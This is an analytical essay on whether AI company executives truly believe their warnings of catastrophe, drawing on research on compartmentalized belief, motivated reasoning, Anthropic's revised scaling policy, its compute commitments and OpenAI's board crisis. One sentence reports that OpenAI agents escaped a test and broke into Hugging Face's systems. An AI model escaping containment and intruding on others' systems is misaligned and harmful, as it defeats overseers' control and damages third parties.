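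Anthropic probably gave up a chance to be first in an enormous market by holding Claude back. That choice was easier for people who feared starting a race, so it was reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders did. The evidence is weaker if they didn't foresee how popular chatbots would become, because they would then have thought they were giving up little. It is also evidence about a small company in 2022, and Anthropic has since chosen to stay at the front of AI development.

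Its most recent signal, as Mowshowitz notes, is its offer to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside the company, without waiting for its competitors. The inspectors are an installment cost because, for as long as they stay, they take up staff time and may discover something embarrassing. A company with sound safety practices has less to fear from them than a careless one, so admitting them is decent evidence of good practice.

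Inviting inspectors in is limited evidence of how worried executives are, because a company that thought catastrophe very unlikely might also do it to reassure customers and regulators before selling shares. Giving those inspectors the power to delay a release would be a stronger signal, because a company that saw little danger would expect to lose sales for nothing. Accepting legal liability for harm, spending heavily on security or handing control to people with no financial stake might also distinguish worried executives from the rest, provided companies lose more from these measures than they gain in good publicity.

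## Compartmentalization and motivated reasoning

Insiders report that some AI executives are as frightened in private as in public, or more so. But people can be sincerely frightened in conversation and set that fear aside at work. They can also talk themselves out of a fear that would keep them from something they want.

An executive who tells an interviewer that there is a 25 percent chance of catastrophe could be in any of four states of mind. He may believe it and take it into account in everything he does, including when he approves a training budget. He may believe it but use the belief only in some settings, such as interviews and late-night conversations, which is compartmentalization. He may have settled on a much lower estimate partly because he wants it to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and still quote 25 percent out of habit. Or he may never have believed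 it and be saying it for effect. The table shows how an executive in each state might behave.

| State of mind | Private forecast, with a reward for accuracy | Company plans | Reaction when someone points out a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that guides everything | About 25 percent | Allow for a 25 percent risk | Explains how the plans follow from the belief |
| Belief active only in some settings | About 25 percent, if the question is a general one | Assume little risk | Surprise, then a change of plan or of number |
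| Low estimate reached because it is convenient | Low, and lower the more he stands to gain | Assume little risk | Defends the low estimate and finds fault with the evidence |
| Belief professed but not held | Low, whatever he stands to gain | Assume little risk | Gives a prepared answer |

A company's plans can at best distinguish a belief that guides everything from the other three states, and they may not even do that, since many sincere believers would also build AI. Private choices can help distinguish self-deception from pretense, as the mortgage managers' purchases and sales of their own homes did.

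### One person with several sets of beliefs

Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. Decision theory usually gives each person one such map, with a single probability for each event, and uses it to explain everything the person does. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that this fails for ordinary behavior. A friend of his was watching a movie when a storm cut the power to the house, so the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer that had also lost power. The friend, who was embarrassed, knew that computers need electricity but had failed to use that knowledge.

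The philosopher David Lewis gave a more persistent example in 1982. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. At least one of these beliefs had to be false. Egan imagines how such a person would act. When someone asks him the way north, he points at right angles to the street if he is on it, but along the track if he is on the train. He has two maps, each of which makes sense, and uses one or the other depending on where he is, rather than acting like someone who believes in an impossible city. Lewis wrote that such a body of beliefs "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

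In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) propose recording a person's beliefs in an "access table", which lists the situations the person may face and the information they can immediately use in each. In their example, Jack's neighbor Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Saying simply that Jack believes Ogden lives there would imply that he can answer both questions, and saying that he doesn't believe it would imply that he can answer neither.

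Such a person chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given the probabilities in the relevant row of his table. Take the earlier executive who thinks catastrophe is five times as bad as success is good. In interviews his probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, so by his own values he shouldn't build. In budget meetings the danger doesn't come to mind and he acts as if the probability were 1 percent, which makes building worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, nearly as much as certain success. He would be sincere in the interview and still approve the budget the same afternoon. There may be no single answer to what he believes. If so, the popular argument's conclusion that he doesn't believe in the danger is neither simply true nor simply false.

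Compartmentalizing can even be useful. Egan suggests that a student who leaves a philosophy class convinced that free will doesn't exist may do best to use that belief only in the seminar room, since nobody can make plans while holding it in mind. Similarly, an executive who pictured everyone's death at every meeting might not be able to run a company. But the student loses little by forgetting about free will when choosing lunch, while the chance of catastrophe is directly relevant to whether the company should train a larger model.

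This account is more plausible for some people than for others. Egan's friend would have seen the mistake as soon as anyone asked whether the computer needed electricity. Interviewers have asked Amodei for years how he can build something he thinks so dangerous, and he has answered in long essays, so he can hardly have missed the question. It is easier to believe of an engineer who worries about extinction at home but doesn't think of it while fixing a bug, or of an executive who has thought hard about whether to build at all but forgets the danger when he sets a release date. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some speakers have never pictured the deaths. That could be true even of someone who answers the interviewer well, because people can reason correctly from a number that has no emotional force for them.

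### How a comfortable belief takes hold

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model of workers in dangerous jobs. As FEE, an American free-market foundation, summarizes it, the workers take the jobs for the higher pay. The thought that they have chosen something dangerous then troubles them, so they come to believe the work is safe. When safety equipment becomes available, they don't buy it.

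Suppose a worker has a 5 percent chance of an accident that would cost him $10,000, and a $200 device would prevent it. The device would save him $500 on average, so he should buy it. If he has persuaded himself that the chance is only 1 percent, he expects it to save him just $100 and doesn't buy it. His belief costs him $300 on average, which he may be willing to pay for peace of mind. Akerlof and Dickens used this model to argue that safety laws can make such workers better off. If the model applied to an AI executive, he would have seen the danger clearly before he took the job and would now spend too little on protection.

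Real workers don't seem to deceive themselves so thoroughly. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, cite earlier evidence that workers' perceptions of risk rise with the actual risk in their industry. In a study of 496 workers described by the economics website Econlib, workers were more likely to call their jobs dangerous in industries with more injuries. Workers in the most dangerous industries might still underestimate the danger, but most evidently don't deny it altogether.

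One person's denial can also encourage another's. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) shows how this can happen even when everyone has seen the same evidence and nobody misleads anyone else. Suppose a group thinks its project has a 90 percent chance of being sound. If all the members persist, each gains 1 when the project is sound and loses 2 when it isn't. Each person who persists also loses 0.1 in effort. One-fifth of a person's result depends on his own choice and four-fifths on what the others do. While he waits, he feels hope or dread, which matters to him 0.3 times as much as the result he expects.

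Then they all receive a warning that the project is unsound. Those who take it in will stop, but those who put it out of their minds will carry on and each lose 0.5, made up of 0.1 in effort and 0.4 in extra damage to themselves.

If everyone else accepts the warning, they stop, and a realist expects a result of 0. If he ignored the warning, he could look forward to a gain of 1, but that hope is worth only 0.3 to him and would lose him 0.5, so he accepts the warning too. If everyone else ignores the warning, a realist knows that he will lose 1.6 because of them. By joining them he gets back his original optimism, an expected gain of 0.7. His expectations improve by 2.3, which is worth 0.69 to him, so he ignores the warning too. The same people could therefore end up all realistic or all deluded.

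Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It happens only when people harm one another by persisting. If their persistence still did some good, other people's optimism would make the bad news easier to face. He expects collective denial to be most common in ventures with new and complex technology, a profitable upside and a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't escape the results of one another's mistakes. Most of this describes frontier AI well. An executive who is sure that his rivals will build anyway can't avoid a catastrophe by stopping, so thinking about it mostly brings him dread.

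Yet people in collective denial should say that the danger is remote, which sounds like Jensen Huang but nothing like Amodei. Motivated reasoning could have affected Amodei's views in a less obvious way. An executive can acknowledge the danger and still feel comfortable building AI if he believes the danger would be greater without his company. In the earlier example, this means putting the risk without his company at 27 percent rather than 23. Nobody can observe that figure, and he has strong reasons to want it to be high, so it is much more vulnerable to wishful thinking than the percentage that journalists quote.

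His employees' agreement may not add much support. In Bénabou's model, subordinates tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial because their future depends so heavily on the leaders' decisions. Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees at Anthropic are the most concerned suggests that its leaders are not teaching staff to ignore the danger, though they could still be teaching staff that the company reduces it.

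### Justifying a choice already made

People also adjust their beliefs to defend past decisions. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) discusses a man who buys a $100 ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. There is a snowstorm on the day of the game, but he drives there anyway, though he would have stayed home if the ticket had been free.

Suppose the game is worth $180 to Bob and driving through the snow is as bad as losing $200. If he stays home, he is down $100. If he goes, he is down 180 − 200 − 100, or $120. But if he stays home, he also has to admit that buying the ticket was a mistake. If he goes, he can tell himself that he loves basketball so much that the game is worth $300, which makes both the purchase and the drive look sensible. In the model, Bob maximizes

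(1 − γ) × (what he really gets) + γ × (how well his choices look under his chosen excuse),

where γ is the weight he puts on justifying himself, and the second term is zero when his choices look perfect. Staying home gives him −100 whatever the weight, because no excuse helps. Going gives him −120 × (1 − γ), which is better if γ is more than one-sixth.

The theory predicts when people will rationalize, whereas a general suspicion that they rationalize does not. It doesn't imply that people always spend more on something because they have already spent money on it. If Bob had paid $100 for a financial contract that would now lose him another $20, he would let it expire, because he can't persuade himself that he likes losing money. He also wouldn't drive through the snow if the ticket had been free and he had lost $100 on an unexpectedly high utility bill, because he would have no decision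 to defend.

Eyster and colleagues also prove that a person's choices can reveal both what he really values and which excuses he is able to adopt. This is more encouraging than the failures of identification discussed earlier, but it requires far more data than anyone has about an executive. The researcher must know what the person would do in every problem where he chooses a set of lotteries with known odds, learns something about the world, and then picks one lottery from that set.

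A simpler consequence of the theory may be testable. A founder who left a good job to start an AI company has a large decision to defend that a professional manager who takes over later does not. If new evidence makes the technology look more dangerous, the founder should be slower than the manager to cut back, even if they have similar shareholdings and know the same facts. The comparison would be imperfect, because founders also differ from managers in ambition and in their initial hopes for AI.

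### Experiments that assign people a side

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people believe something because it suits their position or chose that position because they already believed it. Experimenters can solve this problem by assigning positions at random.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. Half played the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and half played the defendant. Before negotiating in pairs, each student privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a reward for coming close to the actual figure of $30,560. The students' roles should not have affected their predictions, but in the pairs that received no special instructions, plaintiffs predicted $21,783 more on average than defendants.

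The researchers asked the other pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case first. The gap between their predictions fell to $4,676, and only 4 percent of them failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the pairs without the instruction. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had made no difference. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

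*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes another experiment on the same kind of dispute, in which some people learned their role only after reading the file. Their predictions differed much less from their opponents', which suggests that much of the bias comes from reading the evidence with a side already in mind. When other researchers repeated that experiment on computers, knowing the role first reduced settlements much less than in the original, and their statistical analysis favored no effect, so the size of the bias is uncertain. Legal training doesn't seem to remove it, since Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier studies found both lawyers and law students prone to it on average.

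Debaters resemble AI executives more closely, because they argue in public and are good at it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced competitors at international debating tournaments, where organizers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted toward their assigned side, and they became more confident in its position. These effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after the debaters had spent an hour hearing both sides. An earlier version of the study, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), also found that debaters became more willing to donate to causes that matched their side.

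The prospect of earning money by persuading people can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), people who learned that they could profit by convincing others of their ability became more confident about how they had done on an intelligence test, even though they were betting their own money on the result. People also became more persuasive when the researchers raised their confidence. A founder who has to convince investors and recruits that his company is unusually careful may therefore come to believe it more strongly and so raise more money.

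Paying people for accuracy doesn't reliably remove the bias. The students in the lawsuit were biased even though they had an incentive to predict correctly, and multiplying the reward for accuracy by ten did not eliminate the bias among the debaters. But the payments help show that the bias is sincere, because someone who was only pretending to believe in his side would have dropped the pretense when he could earn money for an accurate private forecast. If an AI executive bet a large sum on his own estimate, that would be good evidence that he believed it, but not that he had reached it impartially.

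These experiments also do not support the view that executives have talked themselves into a high p(doom). Believing that the technology is safe serves most of an AI executive's interests, unless warnings help his business more than anyone has yet shown. If motivated reasoning has affected his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, it has more likely made the estimate too low than too high.

### Builders of dangerous technology

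People who design nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI executives than business students are. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent years among weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). They included liberals and active churchgoers as well as conservatives, and many had thought about the ethics of their work. Recruits gradually learned a shared justification, that the weapons existed to prevent nuclear war. Working on tests also made them feel that people could control the bombs.

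The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed doctors who had served the Nazi regime and concluded that some had developed a second self that could function at Auschwitz while the first remained a decent husband and father. He called this "doubling" and later, with Eric Markusen, extended the idea to people who design nuclear weapons and plan their use. Doubling resembles the divided mind that philosophers describe, except that fear and guilt keep the parts separate. Lifton's work shows that ordinary professionals can live with such an extreme division, but it gives no reason to think that AI executives do, or that their work is morally comparable.

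Gusterson was skeptical of the claim that weapons scientists are in denial, because it assumes that terror is the natural response to nuclear weapons and that calm needs a special explanation. He thought that scientists and antinuclear activists had both learned how to feel about the bomb from the people around them. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who feels calm may have joined a community where confidence is normal, and need not be suppressing fear.

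The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for harm. They may say the harm serves a greater good, compare it with something worse, use milder words for it, or pass the responsibility to others. In a 1975 experiment, he and his colleagues found that people gave stronger electric shocks when they shared responsibility for the shock level, and when they had heard the victims described in dehumanizing terms.

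Several defenses of building AI have the form that Bandura described. Musk shifts responsibility to others when he says AI is coming with or without him, and people who argue that authoritarian states would otherwise lead are comparing the danger with a worse one. But an argument that eases someone's conscience can still be correct. If rivals would build the same systems anyway, Musk's remark is true, even though it is also an excuse. Bandura's list can explain why an executive finds an argument attractive, but critics still have to show that the argument is wrong.

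The private fears that Coxon and others have reported from AI companies are evidence against pretense, but they do not show which of the other states of mind is most common there. An observer would have to see how staff choose a launch date or divide computing power between safety and capability to tell whether a belief guides everything they do or only their conversation. If people who give a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at lunch never mention it when making those decisions, and can't say afterwards how they allowed for it, the belief probably guides only their conversation.

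### A diagnosis that fits anyone

A critic can say that a calm executive is in denial and that a worried one is compartmentalizing. If the executive rejects this, the critic can call that defensiveness. The executive can reply that people who have spent their careers warning about AI have their own motives for finding it dangerous. Babcock's disputants expected bias only in the other side, which suggests that the critic and the executive would do the same.

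Philosophers have the same worry about divided minds. Egan warns that if a theorist may give a person a different set of beliefs for every situation, any behavior will fit. Elga and Rayo reply that the situations must be broad enough for the assignment of beliefs to describe a pattern rather than list what the person did. For example, the next budget meeting could refute the claim that an executive forgets the danger in all budget meetings, whereas the claim that he forgot it last Tuesday explains nothing.

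Bénabou and Tirole suggest three signs that distinguish motivated beliefs from ordinary mistakes. First, the errors should favor whatever the person would like to be true. Second, intelligence and education should give little protection against these errors, and can even help people explain away unwelcome evidence. In studies they cite, people who scored best on tests of reasoning were less likely than others to misread neutral data but more likely to misread data on gun control or climate change. Third, a challenge to the belief should provoke anger, whereas someone who was merely mistaken would welcome the information. Anger is weak evidence about AI executives, since an honest one might also be angry if accused of gambling with people's lives.

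Researchers could test for the first sign in the same way at every company. They could ask senior staff, in private, whether the risk of catastrophe would be higher or lower without their own company, and then ask the same question about each rival. If nearly everyone thought that their own company reduced the risk and the others increased it, some of them would have to be wrong, as with the plaintiffs and defendants. Some of the difference might come from staff knowing more about their own company's safety work. Former employees who hold no shares would have much of that knowledge and less reason to be biased, so their answers would help to separate the effect of knowledge from that of bias.

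The researchers could then ask half of the staff to write down the best reasons to think their company makes matters worse, and see whether their estimates changed more than the other half's. If an executive's estimate of the risk without his company fell from 27 to 23 percent after this exercise, he had probably not been giving those reasons their full weight. If it stayed at 27 percent, that would count in his favor, and a critic who still called him self-deceived would need other evidence.

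Companies can also help by saying in advance what would change their minds. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators found that NASA had repeatedly reinterpreted signs of faulty performance as acceptable, so that its idea of normal expanded "as an elastic waistband". Such a shift is easier to see if a company has written down its danger limits beforehand. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it pointed to its competitors and did not claim that the danger had shrunk. Denial in Bénabou's sense would look more like a company keeping its written limits but concluding, each time a model reached one, that the test had been too strict.

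## Why a firm's conduct may not show its chief executive's beliefs

An AI company can act against its chief executive's beliefs even if he never deceives himself, because other people help decide what it does. Suppose he wants to delay training the next model for a year because he thinks it is too dangerous. The board may refuse or replace him, investors and lenders may withhold money, and senior researchers and customers may move to a rival. The company may also have to pay for computing power it no longer needs. The government may object too. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else matters" if the Chinese pull ahead on AI.

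These obstacles make a company's conduct weaker evidence of its leader's beliefs. Suppose 60 percent of executives who believe in the danger would try to stop, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. If every attempt succeeded, 40 percent of the believers' companies and 90 percent of the others would carry on. A disbeliever's company would then be 2.25 times as likely to carry on as a believer's, and an observer who began at even odds should put the chance of disbelief at 69 percent after seeing a company carry on. If only one attempt in five succeeded, 88 percent of the believers' companies and 98 percent of the others would carry on. The ratio would fall to 1.11, and the observer should put the chance of disbelief at 53 percent.

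### How much one executive matters

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) measured the influence of individual managers by following them from one large American company to another. If a manager's old and new employers both started buying competitors after she arrived, the habit was probably hers. The data covered about 600 firms and just over 500 managers from 1969 to 1999, and every manager had spent at least three years at each employer.

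The researchers first predicted each firm's decisions from its usual practice and its changing circumstances. They then added a term for each manager, known as a manager fixed effect. This raised the adjusted R², the share of the variation that a model explains, with a deduction for the number of terms it uses, by more than four percentage points on average. Managers mattered most for takeovers, diversification, dividends, cost-cutting and how comfortably the firm could pay its interest.

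Four points is a modest improvement, and some of it may reflect the board's wishes. Bertrand and Schoar point out that a board might hire an aggressive manager because it has already decided to expand. We can also learn little about founders from their sample, which leaves out anyone who stayed at one company. Only 117 of the managers moved from one chief executive's job to another.

Other economists have questioned the method. A manager's years at a company are consecutive and company policy tends to drift, so an estimate of the manager's effect can include changes that the manager didn't cause. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, matched managers with firms at random and found that the usual test still showed significant manager effects. They also studied companies whose chief executives had left at a time the board had not chosen, for reasons such as death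 or illness. Policy changed no more than usual after these departures, but unusually sharply after other departures. This suggests that boards often replace a chief executive because they want a new policy. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, attempted to replicate the original study and examined whether its claims about managers are falsifiable.

Chief executives may matter more in AI than in other industries. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, argue that in complex environments managers divide their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise, so two similar companies can behave very differently. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, tracked managers who changed firms and found that they affected how exposed a company was to market-wide risk, though this approach may share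 some weaknesses of the earlier study.

Even a large manager effect wouldn't show what the manager believed. Bertrand and Schoar left open whether the differences they found came from preferences, skills or opinions.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and nobody could legally overrule its decisions. Its directors had a duty to the organization's mission of benefiting humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but, like the other investors, had no vote. On November 17, four of the six directors, including Helen Toner and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

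Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the dismissal put in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

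OpenAI's directors had the power to remove Altman as chief executive, but they couldn't keep the company together without him. The staff could decide who led it because they could leave together and had somewhere else to work. Altman was in a stronger position afterwards, which makes OpenAI's later conduct somewhat better evidence of what he wanted.

The employees' support for Altman doesn't show that he could have stopped the company's work. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, attributed his dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. The employees were defending a leader who meant to keep building. If he had asked them to stop, and so to give up much of the value of their shares, they could have made the same threat against him.

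### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It argued that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe, and it gave three other reasons (Anthropic, 2026).

The first was that the capability levels meant to trigger new safeguards had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models had appeared by the time slower laboratory studies finished. The second was that governments had begun to prioritize competitiveness and growth, and there had been little progress on safety at the federal level in the United States. The third was that some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research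 organization RAND that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

A critic could reply that this last reason is why a company would promise to pause. If the necessary safeguards didn't exist, the old policy required Anthropic to wait for them. Anthropic answered that it could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards loosely, but preferred to admit the problem openly. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals go ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before that situation forced it to choose.

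Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing its lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when a less careful rival is close behind. An observer who saw Anthropic continue under the old policy could infer that its leaders either thought their safeguards adequate or were breaking their word. The new policy allows them to continue in some cases even if they think their safeguards inadequate.

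Amodei bears considerable responsibility for this change because, under the policy's rules, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to protect its mission. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

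The criticism returned on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, led a new one called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but "races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

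"Quietly" is hard to defend for the February change, since Anthropic announced it the same day and explained its reasons at length. The company's conduct does contrast with its warnings. But the signatories include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, whom Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies with the movement to accelerate AI. People who disagree this much about the danger can agree that Anthropic's words and deeds don't match without agreeing about what Amodei believes. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

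### Spending commitments of $895 billion

A contract can make a company continue with a project that its chief executive would once have canceled. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 billion and need $80 billion of computing. Before the company signs a contract for the computing, canceling the model means giving up $20 billion in profit. If the contract requires the company to pay the $80 billion whether or not it builds the model, canceling after signing means giving up the full $100 billion. An executive willing to give up as much as $50 billion to avoid a risk of catastrophe would cancel before signing but continue afterwards, even if their values and their estimate of the risk stayed the same.

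On November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in future commitments, mainly for computing and infrastructure (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

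Anthropic's customers have made much weaker promises in return. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. On the November 2 figures, it had to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September. If revenue stopped growing, these payments would slightly exceed it before the company paid any staff. After that, the payments average about $116 billion a year through 2030, or 1.7 times current revenue.

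Anthropic could still afford a short pause. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before its share sale, which raised another $79 billion before fees from 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). The company could survive a pause that stopped revenue from growing for a year, though it would be expensive. A pause of several years could ruin the company unless it raised more money or renegotiated its contracts.

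The total also overstates how binding the contracts are. About $213.8 billion of it comes from agreements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as suppliers obtaining financing, sites and regulatory approval. A contract to buy computing also doesn't oblige a company to train a more dangerous model. Anthropic could use the capacity to serve customers or study safety instead, but that would be a drastic change, because research and development made up about four-fifths of its reported computing costs in the first half of 2026. Customers might also leave if rivals offered newer models, so the contracts give Anthropic a strong reason to keep up.

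### Selection among leaders

Competition can also remove the leaders who would stop development. Suppose ten founders each run an AI company, and six of them would stop if they saw clear evidence of danger. When the evidence appears, three of the six lose their jobs to people who will continue, and the other three stop and their companies fall behind. The seven companies still in the lead are all racing, although most of the founders would have stopped. The leading companies would also all be racing if only one of the ten founders had been willing to stop, so an observer who looks only at those companies can't tell whether most founders were willing.

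The four original founders still in charge are there partly because they were willing to continue. This selection makes the race poor evidence about founders in general, but it doesn't explain why these four kept going. They might think the danger is small, want the glory, or believe that their own companies make AI safer. Selection may also begin earlier, because people who are very afraid of AI are less likely to start an AI company.

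There is little direct evidence of such selection in AI because there are few companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company known for caution, which went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its reputation for safety has evidently not prevented it from becoming a leading company. But no leading company has yet stopped development for long enough to show what would happen to it or its chief executive.

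### What founders chose for themselves

A founder who says his company leaves him no choice has usually chosen its legal structure and investors and approved its largest contracts. Anthropic's founders also kept an unusual degree of control. According to Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. New shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders on most matters, though they can sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' pay and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

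Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and says he is "not worried enough to delay going public". The timing supports this criticism. Amodei called for a slower race in mid-September 2026, and within ten weeks his company had disclosed very large computing commitments and sold shares to the public. If he foresaw that these decisions would make it harder to stop, he can't later use them as a full excuse for not stopping.

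But he may have accepted those constraints because he believes a careful company must stay near the front of AI development, which requires a great deal of computing power. In that case, the contracts show how much he was willing to risk on Anthropic having a good influence, and he could hold that belief while thinking catastrophe quite likely. He would still be responsible for the decision, and he could have looked for ways to commit the company to safer choices in the future.

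He can also resign, which would end his own contribution to the danger even if a less worried successor took over. Speaking out has fewer drawbacks for the cause he cares about, and Amodei has done so repeatedly.

### How far conduct is personal

A chief executive controls some kinds of conduct much more than others. The table puts the most personal first.

| Conduct | Who or what else shapes it | How far it is his own |
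|---|---|---|
| Staying in the post | The board, which can dismiss him but can't make him stay | Almost entirely |
| Essays and interviews | Lawyers and advisers, especially around a share sale | Largely |
| The company's original structure | Co-founders and first investors | Largely, if he is a founder |
| Safety policy | The board and senior safety staff | Shared |
| Long-term contracts | The board, suppliers and lenders | Shared |
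| Pace of research | Rivals, senior researchers and governments | Partly |
| A product's release date | Test results, customers, rivals and regulators | Often very little |

A chief executive's personal conduct can still reveal little about his beliefs. He chooses to stay in his post, but he may do so out of fear, ambition or loyalty. His public remarks are also his own, but he seldom loses much by making them, and they are not entirely free of the company's influence. Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among its risk factors, as Nolan reports, so he has a reason to consider investors when he speaks.

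Staff and governments can also make a company more cautious than its head. An executive who thinks the danger is remote may still fund safety research to keep his best scientists. According to Axios, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced development in 2026 after its agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman's own fear could have led to the pause, but so could pressure from his researchers or worry about lawsuits. The Next Web reports that Anthropic withheld its most powerful model on safety grounds and released a version of it four days before filing for its share sale. It adds that the company called for a coordinated pause across the industry, and that the government then imposed an uncoordinated one.

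In the earlier example, where one attempt to stop in five succeeded, 12 percent of the believers' companies stopped and 2 percent of the others did. A stop was six times as likely if the executive believed in the danger. If there were also a 10 percent chance that employees or regulators would force a stop regardless of the executive's beliefs, about 21 percent of the believers' companies would stop, compared with about 12 percent of the others, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to about 1.8.

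## Telling changed minds from changed incentives

A chief executive has more control over his essays and interviews than over his company's release dates, but what he says in them changes over time. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote that "we must slow the pace". New evidence may have changed his mind, or the change may be incentive drift, in which what a person says or believes follows his interests, perhaps without his noticing.

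### What honest updating requires

Nobody who updates honestly can expect to be more worried next year than he is now. If he knew that next year's evidence would raise his estimate, he would already have a reason to raise it. Today's credence must therefore equal the average of the credences he might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is:

p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)].

Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and is waiting for the result of a safety test. He thinks the model has a one-in-four chance of failing, which would raise his estimate to 50 percent, and a three-in-four chance of passing, which would lower it to 10 percent. The weighted average is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10, or 20 percent. His estimate is more likely to fall than to rise, but the rise would be larger, so the average change he expects is zero.

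The rule applies to credences, not policies. Someone whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe stays at 20 percent may know that he will favor a slowdown in three years, because the models worth spending the extra time on won't exist until then. A change of policy alone is therefore not a sign of dishonest updating.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test. They measure the movement of a person's credence, p, by adding up the squared changes. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent and zero when the person is sure. For an honest updater, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the person eventually learns the truth, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement over the whole period is p(1 − p) at the starting credence.

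For example, someone about to watch two coin tosses gives two heads a 25 percent chance. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, she rises to 50 percent and then goes to either 0 or 100 percent, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average of the two totals is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

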